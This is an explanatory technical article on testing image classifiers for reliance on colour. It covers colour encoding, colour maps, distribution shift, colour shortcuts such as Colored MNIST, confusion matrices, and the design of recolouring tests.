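# Testing image classifiers for dependence on colour, and reading their errors in confusion matrices

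## Colour maps, distribution shift and confusion matrices

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. In *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023) trained one on handwritten digits that were all green. It labelled 99% of new green digits correctly, but only 21% of the same digits in horizontal bands of red, green and blue.

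Random guessing among ten digits scores about 10%. This change was a recolouring, meaning that it altered the images' colours but not their shapes or correct labels. A recolouring test compares a classifier's results before and after such a change. Recolouring also happens unintentionally. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, give the example of hospitals whose equipment leaves different stains on images of cells. A new camera or a different lamp can have a similar effect.

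### Colour as numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel consists of three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for the strength of its red, green and blue (RGB). In an example from Oregon State University's *Deep Learning in Vision*, a pixel with the values 10, 14 and 247 is a very bright blue. Three values of 255 make white, and three zeros make black. The red, green and blue values form three separate grids, called channels, and the network receives only these. The green digits were 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so each consisted of three grids of 1,024 numbers, with only zeros in the red and blue grids. Making such a digit red moves the pattern from the green grid to the red one.

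People usually describe a colour as bluish, pale or dark rather than by its RGB values, and hue, saturation and luminance measure these qualities. Hue is a position on the colour wheel. In the common HSV system (hue, saturation, value), red is at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°, with red again at 360°. Saturation measures how far a colour is from grey. HSV calculates it as the difference between a pixel's largest and smallest channels, divided by the largest. The bright blue pixel above has a hue of about 239° and a saturation of (247 − 10) / 247, or 96%. A grey pixel has three equal channels, so its saturation is zero and it has no hue. *The Shape of Events* (2026) recolours photographs by rotating every hue around the wheel in 30° steps, which gives twelve versions of each picture and leaves greys unchanged.

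Luminance is the brightness of a colour as the human eye weighs it. The documentation of Matplotlib, a plotting library for the programming language Python, recommends converting colours to grey with a weighted sum of the three channels, the weights following human perception. A common choice is

luminance ≈ 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.

This formula is an approximation, because luminance strictly depends on physical light rather than on stored pixel values. With a channel value of 255, pure green has a luminance of 150, pure red 76 and pure blue 29. Recolouring a digit from green to blue with the same channel values therefore changes its hue and also reduces its luminance by about four fifths.

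Many scientific images have no colours of their own. A thermal camera records one temperature per pixel, and software then adds colour using a colour map, a rule that turns each value into a colour. Ware, Turton and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Perceptual Uniformity of Color Sequences for Feature Discrimination*, call this pseudocolouring. The rule is usually a look-up table. To colour temperatures between 10 and 35 °C, the software rescales each temperature to a position between 0 and 1 and takes the colour stored at that position. The table below shows such a look-up table for this range, with six equally spaced colours from a popular map called viridis, which the programmer ericdill (2017) lists in *6 element viridis colormap*. The luminances follow from the formula above.

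| Temperature | Position | Red, green, blue | Appearance | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0.0 | 68, 1, 84 | dark purple | 30 |
| 15 °C | 0.2 | 65, 68, 135 | slate blue | 75 |
| 20 °C | 0.4 | 42, 120, 142 | blue-green | 99 |
| 25 °C | 0.6 | 34, 168, 132 | green | 124 |
| 30 °C | 0.8 | 122, 209, 81 | light green | 168 |
| 35 °C | 1.0 | 253, 231, 37 | yellow | 215 |

Viridis gets steadily lighter as the value rises. Jet, an older rainbow map, starts at dark blue, gets lighter through cyan and yellow, then darkens to dark red. According to Matplotlib, nobody can interpret a jet plot once it is printed in grey. Replacing viridis with jet changes nearly every number in the three grids but none of the temperatures. It also changes the collection's palette, the set of colours that appears in its images.

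The choice of colour map also affects what people can see. Ware and colleagues asked participants to click where a striped pattern became too faint to make out. Participants could see faint stripes well at the ends of a rainbow map but not in its green middle, while with viridis they could see them almost equally well throughout. This result about human vision does not automatically apply to networks, but a network trained on coloured images, like a human viewer, receives only the colours and not the measurements behind them.

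### What a convolutional network does

Most classifiers in recolouring experiments are convolutional networks. LeCun (2010) describes these as a series of trainable stages, each of which turns one set of grids into another, called feature maps. For a colour image, the first stage's input grids are the colour channels.

Each stage uses filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights. A filter might measure 3 pixels by 3 pixels by 3 channels, which makes 27 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the 27 products and writes the sum into the feature map at that spot. It then shifts the filter along and repeats the calculation. The result is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical edge with light on its left. Lecture notes from Université Paris 1 list three advantages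 of this design: each unit depends only on a small neighbourhood, one set of weights serves the whole image, and later layers combine small patterns into larger ones. The final layers turn the last feature maps into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The network that Elavarthi and colleagues built for their digits is small by current standards, with three convolutional layers and about 1.5 million adjustable numbers.

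Training sets those numbers using labelled examples. It also learns how to turn raw pixel values into useful features, a step that experts had to design in older pattern-recognition systems (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). The weights start out random. The network scores a batch of labelled images, and a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. The training program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and moves it a little in that direction. Elavarthi and colleagues went through their training images 50 times in this way and kept the version of the network that did best on images held back for checking.

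This procedure does not separate colour from shape. A first-layer filter has 27 weights, nine each for red, green and blue, and training adjusts them all by the same rule. The classifier can come to use colour, shape or both, as long as this lowers the loss on the training images. The usual check after training is in-distribution accuracy, the share of correct answers on new images drawn in the same way as the training images. The 99% accuracy on green digits is an example.

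### Distribution shift and the three roles of colour

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets later. Wiles and colleagues make this exact by describing every image through its attributes, such as shape and colour, one of which is the label. The probability of meeting a certain image with certain attributes then splits into two factors:

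p(attributes, image) = p(attributes) × p(image | attributes).

Their assumption is that only the first factor shifts. A red heart looks the same in training and afterwards, but red hearts may become more common or less. When the colours differ and the task does not, the difference is a colour-map shift (the term covers ordinary photographs as well as images made with a colour map). For a label and a colour the first factor splits again:

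p(label, colour) = p(label | colour) × p(colour).

Either part can change. Which one does makes a large difference to what a classifier is likely to get wrong.

Suppose first that p(colour) changes. In the case of unseen colours, a colour that had probability zero in training appears in the test set, and colour is independent of the label in both sets. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with squares, ellipses and hearts, using blue images in the test set but none in the training set. Wiles and colleagues also require at least two colours in training, because a network that has seen several can learn that colour is irrelevant. The all-green digits fail this condition. They are a harsher test than the definition allows, because the network could not learn anything about colour from its training images.

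Now suppose that p(label | colour) changes instead. In another training set from Jeon and colleagues, every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A classifier that used colour alone would get all of these images right. On a test set with every shape equally common in every colour, it would be right one time in three, the same as guessing. Relying on colour because it predicted the label in training is a colour shortcut, which the research literature usually calls a "spurious correlation". A shortcut biases the classifier towards a specific wrong label for each familiar colour, such as heart for a blue square, whereas in the unseen-colours case training attached no label to any colour.

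Real datasets can contain both problems. Jeon and colleagues build examples in which the background colour is correlated with the object's shape and the object appears in only some of its possible colours. Across 168 pairs of training and test data, they found that combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones, though the hardest shift in a combination tended to determine how much performance fell.

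Both cases treat colour as a nuisance, but in fruit it is evidence of ripeness. The American grading rules, in eCFR's *United States Standards for Fresh Tomatoes* (1973), use colour as "an indication of the stage of ripeness". A tomato counts as "green" if its whole surface is green, as a "breaker" once up to 10% of the surface has begun to turn, and as "red" when red covers more than 90%. Designers of fruit-picking robots also use colour to judge ripeness. *YOLO26-RipeLoc Lite* (2026) presents a tomato detector with an added component that favours the channels most useful for telling colours apart. Ganapathi, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *AerialYield-B2D*, published images of 30,195 blueberries in five stages of ripeness, assigned by colour without a laboratory test of maturity. Changing a green berry to blue in one of these images would also change its correct label, so it would not be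 a recolouring in the sense used above, and a classifier should change its answer.

Whether a classifier should ignore colour depends on the task. Wiles and colleagues note that the same correlation between shape and colour is harmless if the label is colour but ruins the result if the label is shape. Ignoring colour can also reduce accuracy. *Vision-language classification of Torsades de Pointes risk from pseudo-coloured ECG images* (2026) reports on the use of software-coloured heart tracings to find patients at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers over the classes, was 0.078 higher with coloured tracings than with colourless ones. A model with no training on the task marked all 4,754 colourless images as positive, but with colour it correctly marked 972 as negative.

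Some colour cues are useful only some of the time. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, found a network that distinguished tree species partly by seasonal colours. Autumn leaves do differ between species, but this is little help in June. They regard the cue as a bias that more varied photographs would correct. Even for tomatoes, only some colour changes are evidence of ripeness, since warm light can make an unripe tomato look redder. Anyone running a recolouring test must first decide which colour changes should not affect the classifier's answer.

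### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows which wrong labels a classifier gave, while accuracy is only the share of all images it labelled correctly. The matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images in that combination. Here is an invented example for 200 images of the digits 1, 4 and 7.

| True digit | Predicted 1 | Predicted 4 | Predicted 7 | Total |
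|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 2 | 8 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 115 | 42 | 43 | 200 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. They add up to 90 + 40 + 30 = 160, so accuracy is 160 / 200, or 80%.

Recall is the share of a class's images that get the right label, calculated from one row of the confusion matrix. For the 7s it is 30 / 50, or 60%. It is 80% for the 4s and 90% for the 1s. The balanced accuracy is the plain average of the three, 77%. It is lower than the ordinary accuracy because the 1s, which have the highest recall, make up half the images.

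Precision is the share of images given a label that actually belong to that class, and it is calculated from a column of the matrix. The classifier labelled 115 images as 1, and 90 of them were 1s, so its precision for that class is 78%. Precision is 40 / 42, or 95%, for 4 and 30 / 43, or 70%, for 7. A class can have high recall without high precision. The 1s have the best recall in the table but only middling precision, because the classifier labelled 20 of the 7s as 1s.

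Raw counts mislead when classes differ in size. Row normalisation deals with this by dividing every cell by the total of its row:

| True digit | Predicted 1 | Predicted 4 | Predicted 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Each row now sums to 1, and the diagonal holds the recalls. The classifier mistook more 1s than 4s for 7s (8 against 5), but a larger share of the 4s (10% against 8%). Fröhlich and colleagues also put true classes in rows and give each cell as a fraction of its true class, but other authors put true classes in columns. The function `sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix` in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns raw counts by default. It can also divide them by the totals of the true classes, the totals of the predicted classes or the number of all images. If it divides by the predicted totals, the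 diagonal shows precision and the rows no longer sum to 1.

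## Why a near-perfect classifier fails when the colours change

A classifier can fail on new colours because training left the weights for those colours at their random starting values, or because colour predicted the label in training and the classifier came to rely on it. In both cases it can still score very well on new images in the training colours.

### Unseen colours: the green digits

The green digits described earlier come from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in greyscale. Elavarthi and colleagues made three coloured versions of it. The first is the all-green one. In the second, each image is randomly assigned to the red, green or blue channel. The third is the banded one, with the three colours in random order. All three versions keep the original brightness values, so they contain the same shapes. The colour of an image has nothing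 to do with its digit. They also coloured FashionMNIST, a similar collection of greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, in these three ways.

A network trained only on green images gave these results:

| Test images | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| All green | 99% | 91% |
| Red, green or blue | 40% | 49% |
| Bands of all three colours | 21% | 25% |

The 40% is an average of two very different results. About a third of the images in the second test set are green, and on those the network should still be right 99% of the time. If r is its accuracy on the red and blue digits, then

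0.40 = (1/3) × 0.99 + (2/3) × r,

which gives r ≈ 0.105. On digits in the other two colours, the network was therefore no better than chance. In the banded images one band of each digit is still green, which probably explains why accuracy there was 21% and not 10%.

The collapse is not always complete, since the same calculation for clothing gives 28% on red and blue images, well above chance. Elavarthi and colleagues also trained three standard networks on green digits, and all three did badly on the second test set. VGG16 scored 39%, ResNet-50 43% and MobileNetV2 49%, which works out at about 9%, 15% and 25% on the red and blue digits. The training images cause the failure, because the original network scored 99% on the second test set when it was trained on images in all three colours.

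### Why the weights for a missing colour never change

The failure follows from the way training adjusts the 27 weights of a first-layer filter. At each position the filter's response is the weighted sum of the pixel values beneath it, plus a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₇x₂₇ + b.

To adjust a weight, the training program needs the gradient, meaning the rate at which the loss L changes as that weight changes. By the chain rule of calculus this is

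∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂z) × xᵢ,

added up over all positions and all images in the batch. The gradient of a weight is thus proportional to the pixel value it multiplies. In a green digit the red and blue values are all zero, so 18 of the 27 gradients are zero in every image. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight at each step. Those 18 weights therefore end training exactly where they began, at random numbers.

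Each filter applies nine of these random weights to a red digit. The filter still responds, often strongly, but its response is not systematically related to its response to the same digit in green. The later layers were trained on feature maps from green digits, so the label they produce from the unfamiliar maps is more or less arbitrary. Random filtering preserves some crude information, such as how much of the image an object covers, which may be why the result for clothing stayed above chance.

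*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a general version of this for training data that occupy only some of the available directions. Green digits are an example: each image has 3,072 numbers, but at most 1,024 of them ever differ from zero. When gradient descent trains the first layer of a two-layer network on such data, the part of each weight vector that lies in the unused directions keeps its initial value. If there are enough unused directions, a small change to an image in a well-chosen one can flip the network's prediction. Turning a green digit red is a much larger change, because it moves the whole image into unused directions. The theorem covers two-layer, two-class networks without convolution, so its exact bounds do not apply to the digit classifiers, but the argument about first-layer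 gradients does.

### From pure green to any single tint

Few collections are pure green, but many have a single tint, such as photographs taken under one coloured lamp. Suppose that every pixel is a brightness s multiplied by one fixed colour v, written as three numbers for red, green and blue. Each spot in the filter has three weights, one per channel. Their gradient is

(∂L/∂z) × s × v,

which is always some multiple of v. Gradient descent can therefore move the three weights only along the direction of v, and leaves them at their starting values in the two directions at right angles to it.

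This makes it possible to work out what the filter does with a new tint v′. Any new tint splits into a part along v and a remainder u at right angles to it:

v′ = c × v + u, where c = (v · v′) / (v · v).

The dot stands for the sum of the products of matching channels, and c measures how far the two tints overlap. Leaving the constant b aside, the filter's response splits in the same way:

response to v′ = c × (response to the same image in tint v) + (untrained response to u).

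If the training tint is pure green, (0, 1, 0), then pure red has c = 0 and the trained response disappears. Half-strength green has c = 0.5 and no remainder, so it acts like a dimmer version of the same image. Yellow, (1, 1, 0), has c = 1 and a remainder of pure red, so the filter gives its full trained response plus a random response of similar size. The damage depends on the overlap c and the strength of the remainder, and distance on the colour wheel measures neither.

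If the training images come in two tints, the weights can learn only within a plane of colour space. With three tints, none a mixture of the other two, the weights can learn in the whole space. Untrained directions then cannot cause failures, but the network may still treat colours differently.

The derivation assumes raw pixel values and plain gradient descent. Most training programs depart from this in at least one of the following ways.

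*Input standardisation* subtracts a mean from each channel and divides the result by a standard deviation. Programmers often take both numbers from a different, larger image collection. An empty red channel then holds a nonzero constant, so the red weights do receive gradients. But away from the image's borders, all nine red weights in a filter receive the same gradient, so they can only shift up or down together. They cannot learn an edge or any other pattern, and the filter still applies its initial random pattern to a red digit.

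If the numbers used for rescaling instead come from the training images, a tint with some red, green and blue in it turns grey, because all three channels hold identical values after rescaling. Rescaling also magnifies channels that were faint in training. If a new image has twenty times as much red as the training images had, its red channel reaches the network at twenty times the familiar strength. A channel that was empty in training has a standard deviation of zero, so the program has to add a small number to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by that small number makes any value that later appears in the channel enormous.

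*Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, so weights with no gradient fade towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, they keep about 37% of their starting value after 20,000 steps. This helps with yellow digits, because the random response to their red part fades while the trained response to their green part remains. It doesn't help with red digits, which come to resemble a blank image. Melamed and colleagues also found that enough weight decay, or smaller starting weights, makes a network more robust to changes in the unused directions. This robustness helps when recolouring adds a colour to an image, but not when it removes the green.

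*Adaptive optimisers* such as Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, divide each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients. A weight whose gradient is always zero still does not change, but a weight on a faint channel now changes about as much as one on a strong channel. Training then changes the weights along an even mixture of all the non-empty channels, so the overlap with v no longer predicts the response.

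### Colored MNIST: when colour predicts the label

In the green digits, colour carried no information about the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset in which it carries more than the shape does. Their Colored MNIST has two classes and takes three steps to make:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
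2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. Choose a colour that usually agrees with the final label, red for 1 and green for 0. It agrees 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in a second and only 10% in the test set.

The scores of simple rules follow from these percentages. A rule that uses only colour is right for 80% and 90% of the two training sets, or 85% of them together, and for 10% of the test set. One that uses only shape, and reads every digit perfectly, is right 75% of the time everywhere, because a quarter of the labels contradict the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small network without convolutions on both training sets together, ten times over, and compared it with the same kind of network trained on greyscale images:

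| Classifier | Training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary network, colour images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary network, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network trained on coloured images did far worse than guessing on the test set because it kept following colour after the association had reversed. If a classifier identifies digits perfectly and follows shape in a fraction f of the images where shape and colour disagree, its expected test accuracy is 0.10 + 0.65f. The network's accuracy of 17.1% gives an f of about 0.11, so it followed colour in roughly eight out of nine of those images.

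Following colour was the right choice on the training data. Shape is right with probability 0.75 and colour with probability 0.85, so when a digit's shape points to 1 and its colour to 0, the odds favour colour by 0.25 × 0.85 to 0.75 × 0.15, or nearly two to one. No rule can beat 85% on fresh images made like the training ones. The network's 87.4% is slightly higher, presumably because it memorised some of the noisy training labels.

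The dataset is still a standard test. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses the same label noise and colour reversal, and *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) raises the agreement between colour and label in training to 99% to compare training algorithms. But the dataset doesn't show whether a network would use colour if shape predicted the label better.

### Why training uses colour even when shape would do

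Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, removed the label noise. In their variant the label always matches the digit. They gave each image a random colour and then discarded images selectively, until colour agreed with the label as often as in the original: 80% and 90% in training and 10% in testing. Shape was now a perfect guide and colour an imperfect one. Ordinary training gave the following test accuracies:

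| Training images | With label noise | Without label noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 53% |
| 5,000 | 25% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 84% |
| 30,000 | 30% | 90% |
| 60,000 | 28% | 92% |

Much of the failure on Colored MNIST thus comes from its noisy labels, and more data barely helps while the labels are noisy. Without the noise, a large training set nearly removes the problem, but a network trained on only 1,000 images was still wrong almost half the time, even though the shapes alone were enough to label every image correctly.

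In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) try to explain failures of this second kind. They divide the training images into a majority whose colour agrees with the label and a minority whose colour does not. They identify two ways this imbalance leads a classifier to use colour, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

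Geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. A linear classifier scores each image with a weighted sum of its features and picks the class by the sign of the score. Many sets of weights can classify every training image correctly. Gradient descent, if it runs long enough, approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training image a score with the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more images by shape takes larger weights, possibly because a larger collection contains more unusual examples. They measured this increase on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but did not prove that it must occur.

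If that is so, colour saves effort. A classifier that uses only shape needs weights large enough to fit the whole collection. With some weight on colour, it can deal with the majority cheaply, and needs shape only for the few images in the minority. The combination takes smaller weights overall, so the max-margin classifier uses colour. If q is the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all images, then the weight on colour satisfies

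1 − 2√q ≤ colour weight ≤ 1/q − 1,

where colour is coded as +1 or −1. Suppose that the minority is so small that q = 0.01. The colour weight is then at least 0.8, and swapping the colour of an image changes its score by at least 1.6. That is enough to take an image from a score of 1 to −0.6, on the wrong side. When the two groups are about equal in size, q is close to 1 and the upper limit falls to almost zero.

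The theorem covers linear classifiers, but its main prediction, that dependence on colour grows as the minority shrinks, can be tested on deeper networks. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, drew a coloured border around each CIFAR-10 photograph, with one colour for each class, and varied how often the colour matched the class. They then tested a six-layer network on photographs without borders:

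| Border matches class in training | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

Accuracy stayed far above chance even when only one border in twenty was mismatched. When no borders were mismatched, the network learned nothing useful about the objects themselves. The paper's explanation is less convincing than these measurements. The paper assumes that classifiers relying on a shortcut have larger weights than those relying on shape, which is the opposite of geometric skew. One step of its argument also requires those weights to be smaller.

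### Bluish and greenish cats and dogs

Geometric skew can also arise when colour and label are unrelated. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs without regard to the animal. They took one channel of each photograph and split it between green and blue, leaving red empty. Bluish images were 95% blue and 5% green, and greenish images were the reverse. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training images were greenish. When every test image was greenish, the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network, fell by 20 percentage points or more. The drop was smaller when greenish images made up a tenth of the training set.

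Their explanation uses the sum and the difference of the two channels. Blue plus green gives the original picture whatever the tint, so a change of tint would not affect a classifier that relied on the sum. Blue minus green gives 0.9 times the picture in a bluish image and −0.9 times the picture in a greenish one, like a photographic negative. In training, the difference separated cats from dogs nearly as well as the sum did, because it failed only on the 20 or so greenish images. A max-margin classifier therefore uses both. On greenish test images, the difference changes sign and counts towards the wrong animal.

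The tint formula leads to the same conclusion. If a filter has weights only for green and blue, training on bluish images changes them only along the direction (0.05, 0.95). A greenish image's overlap c with that direction is about 0.10, so only about a tenth of the trained response remains. In a companion experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues split MNIST digits between two channels. A network trained on digits mostly in one channel lost accuracy when the digits moved to the other. Networks trained on an even split, or on digits weighted towards either channel, lost much less. For an even split, the overlap with either channel is 1, so the formula predicts that the full trained response remains, along with an untrained remainder.

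These examples do not fit clearly into either of the two kinds of failure, because colour did not predict the label but a feature that depended on colour did. A classifier can therefore still fail if one tint is very rare, even when every class contains the same mix of colours.

### Statistical skew and the order of learning

The effect of statistical skew depends on how long the classifier trains. Nagarajan and colleagues consider a dataset in which shape is a single number equal to the label, +1 or −1, and colour is another number that matches the label with probability p. The max-margin classifier for this dataset ignores colour completely. At the start of training, however, all images have about the same loss, so they count equally in the first step. That step changes the shape weight in proportion to 1 and the colour weight in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If colour matches the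 label in 90% of images, the colour weight therefore grows 0.8 times as much as the shape weight.

Later steps gradually reduce this reliance on colour, since colour gives wrong answers for the minority, but the correction slows as the loss falls and the gradients shrink. The ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and it starts higher when p is larger. The ratio at t = 1,000 would not halve until t reached about 1,000,000. In practice, training stops long before colour has lost its influence.

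To separate this effect from the geometric one, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on two copies of each of 30,000 MNIST images, one with the added colour signal agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. For a second network, they duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates cannot change which weights fit the data, so the geometry was identical, but the second network was more vulnerable to changes in the signal. An equivalent test on CIFAR-10 gave the same result, although even the network trained on balanced data was not fully robust there. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to how neural networks learn.

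Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer theoretical support for the idea that networks learn colour early and help explain why. They use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how each training step changes a network's output. Here the output is a sum of features, and the error along each feature shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λ is a number specific to the feature. Features shared by large clusters of training images, such as all those whose colour agrees with the label, have a larger λ. If λ is ten times as large for colour as for shape, the shape error has fallen by only about 10% when the colour error has fallen by 63%.

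Lim and colleagues qualify the geometric account by showing that colour can keep its influence after training has finished, even with a method that prevents training from favouring large margins. In their analysis, this happens because images within a cluster vary. Suppose two large clusters each hold 45% of the images and two small ones 5% each, with cluster centres at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin. If the variance within the clusters is 0.5, their formula gives a large cluster's feature a weight of 0.47 and a small one's 0.09. Without any variance, all four weights would be equal. The proofs are for linear networks, but experiments with a ResNet-18 on real photographs were consistent with this result.

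Colour also accounts for much of the variation in pixel values. In a two-class Colored MNIST with 90% agreement, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) measured the share due to whether a digit was red or green at 25.4%. The paper argues that networks first learn the features that vary most, which are often backgrounds or colours. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the theory to a nonlinear task, where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. The paper proves that an amount of data that is enough to learn this rule is no longer enough when a simpler feature also predicts the label.

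The effect is visible in individual units of a trained network. In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) trained a small convolutional network on digits, giving each digit its own colour, and looked at which images most strongly activated each of the 50 units just before the output. One unit responded most to green 0s and another to pink 5s. When the researchers reshuffled the same colours among the digits, both units responded to other digits, at 91% and 84% of their earlier peaks, because they had been detecting colour. A third unit still followed the shape of the digit, at 71% of its earlier peak.

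When familiar colours appeared on the wrong digits, colour-detecting units still responded and misled the classifier, but at least one of them responded much less to entirely new colours. This unit, which detected dark yellow, reached 84% of its earlier peak when that colour was present, but only 23% when all the colours were new. A small constant shift in all the original colours changed little.

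### What in-distribution accuracy can show

In-distribution accuracy cannot predict accuracy on unseen colours. On green images, the 18 red and blue weights in every first-layer filter of the green-digit network multiply only zeros, so replacing them with any other numbers would not change any score. A network that reads every red digit correctly and one that misreads them all can therefore have identical results on green digits, and a larger test set in the same colours would not help to tell them apart.

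Accuracy on familiar images can sometimes reveal that a classifier relies on a colour shortcut. On Colored MNIST, no classifier can score more than 75% on new images by shape alone, so one that scores 85% must be using colour. This comparison requires knowing the highest accuracy possible from shape alone. Where the rate of label noise is unknown, a network trained on greyscale images gives a rough estimate, such as the 73% in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment. The comparison fails when shape predicts the label perfectly, because a classifier that relies on shape and one that relies on a strong colour shortcut can then both score close to 100%.

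Accuracy is more informative when the in-distribution test images are split by whether their colour agrees with the label. If 90% of them agree, a classifier that uses only colour scores 90% overall, but 100% on the agreeing images and 0% on the rest. This check requires a record of each image's colour and enough images in the smaller group, but no recolouring. In a test set with the same proportions as the cats and dogs, about one image in a thousand would be greenish, too few for a reliable figure. If colour and label agree in every image, the smaller group is empty, and only images with changed colours can show whether the classifier relies on colour.

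## Building a recolouring test

Building a recolouring test means deciding which colour change to prepare for, how to recolour the images, which controls to run, and how many images, training runs and palettes to use.

### Step 1: State the expected colour change

The tester should first write down which colour change the classifier will be exposed to in use, and whether its predictions should stay the same under that change. De and Pedersen's *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* lists several natural causes of colour change in photography: faulty sensors, colour filters, later image processing and the limited range of colours a device can reproduce. Many of these tint the whole picture, so tints or small hue rotations make a suitable test.

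Colours in scientific images often change because of software. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) points out that the colours of a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a sound over time, depend on the plotting tool and its version. MATLAB, a program for technical computing, used the jet colour map by default for years and now uses parula, which runs from blue through green to yellow. A classifier trained on the older pictures needs a test that replaces jet with parula. Good results on rotated hues would be weak evidence that it can handle the new map.

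For a thermal camera, the statement might be "Images will use the jet or viridis colour map for temperatures from 10 to 35 °C, and the label must not depend on which." Writing it in advance also stops the tester from trying ten recolourings and reporting only the worst. If colour is part of the evidence for the label, as it is for ripening fruit, the tester has to specify in the statement which colour changes are harmless.

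### Step 2: Choose the recolouring

Seven kinds of recolouring are in common use. They differ in what they leave intact, and so in what a drop in accuracy means.

| Recolouring | Preserves | Changes or loses | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Luminance | Hue and saturation | Needing colour of some kind |
| Channel permutation | The three numbers in each pixel, though not their order; greys | Hue and luminance | Being misled by wrong colours |
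| One channel copied into all three | Edges visible in that channel | Hue, saturation and edges visible only in the other channels | Needing the other channels |
| Hue rotation | HSV saturation and value; greys | Hue and luminance | Dependence on particular hues |
| Negative | Position and strength of edges | Reverses the order of luminance; turns hues by 180° | Dependence on light shapes against dark, or the reverse |
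| Colour-map swap | The measurements, if each value has its own colour in both maps | Nearly all pixel values, and sometimes the order of luminance | Dependence on one colour map |
| Colours reassigned between classes | The palette | The link between colour and class | A colour shortcut |

Greyscale and channel permutation work well as a pair. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) uses greyscale to test the effect of missing colour and a permutation to test the effect of wrong colour. The permutation turns red into blue, green into red and blue into green, so a strawberry becomes blue. If accuracy is lower on the permuted images than on the grey ones, the wrong colours probably did harm beyond the loss of the right ones. With ordinary training, accuracy was lower on the permuted images in all six of the paper's datasets. This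 permutation is the same as rotating every hue by 240° in HSV, so that rotation would not count as a separate test.

Turning an image grey can leave traces of its colours, because a yellow object is usually lighter than a blue one. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) therefore adds histogram equalisation, which spreads each image's brightness values evenly over the available range. The paper checks the result with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features. On photographs of recoloured objects, a probe trained to predict the colour each object had before conversion did little better than always guessing the most common colour. Another probe could still predict the colour that such objects normally have, presumably because their shape identifies them. The first probe is a useful check that a recolouring has removed the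 original colour information.

Copying one channel into all three produces a grey image without setting any channel to zero. De and Pedersen instead zeroed one or two channels, which also darkens the picture. When only blue is left, no pixel can have a luminance above 29. The networks mostly classified these blue images as underwater subjects such as jellyfish, which the blue tint could explain, or as night scenes, which may be due to the darkness.

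A hue-rotation test needs more than one angle, because *The Shape of Events* found that an ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply at some angles but not at others. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) evaluates networks on unseen colours by training on digits with hues from 0° to 120° and testing on hues from 120° to 360°.

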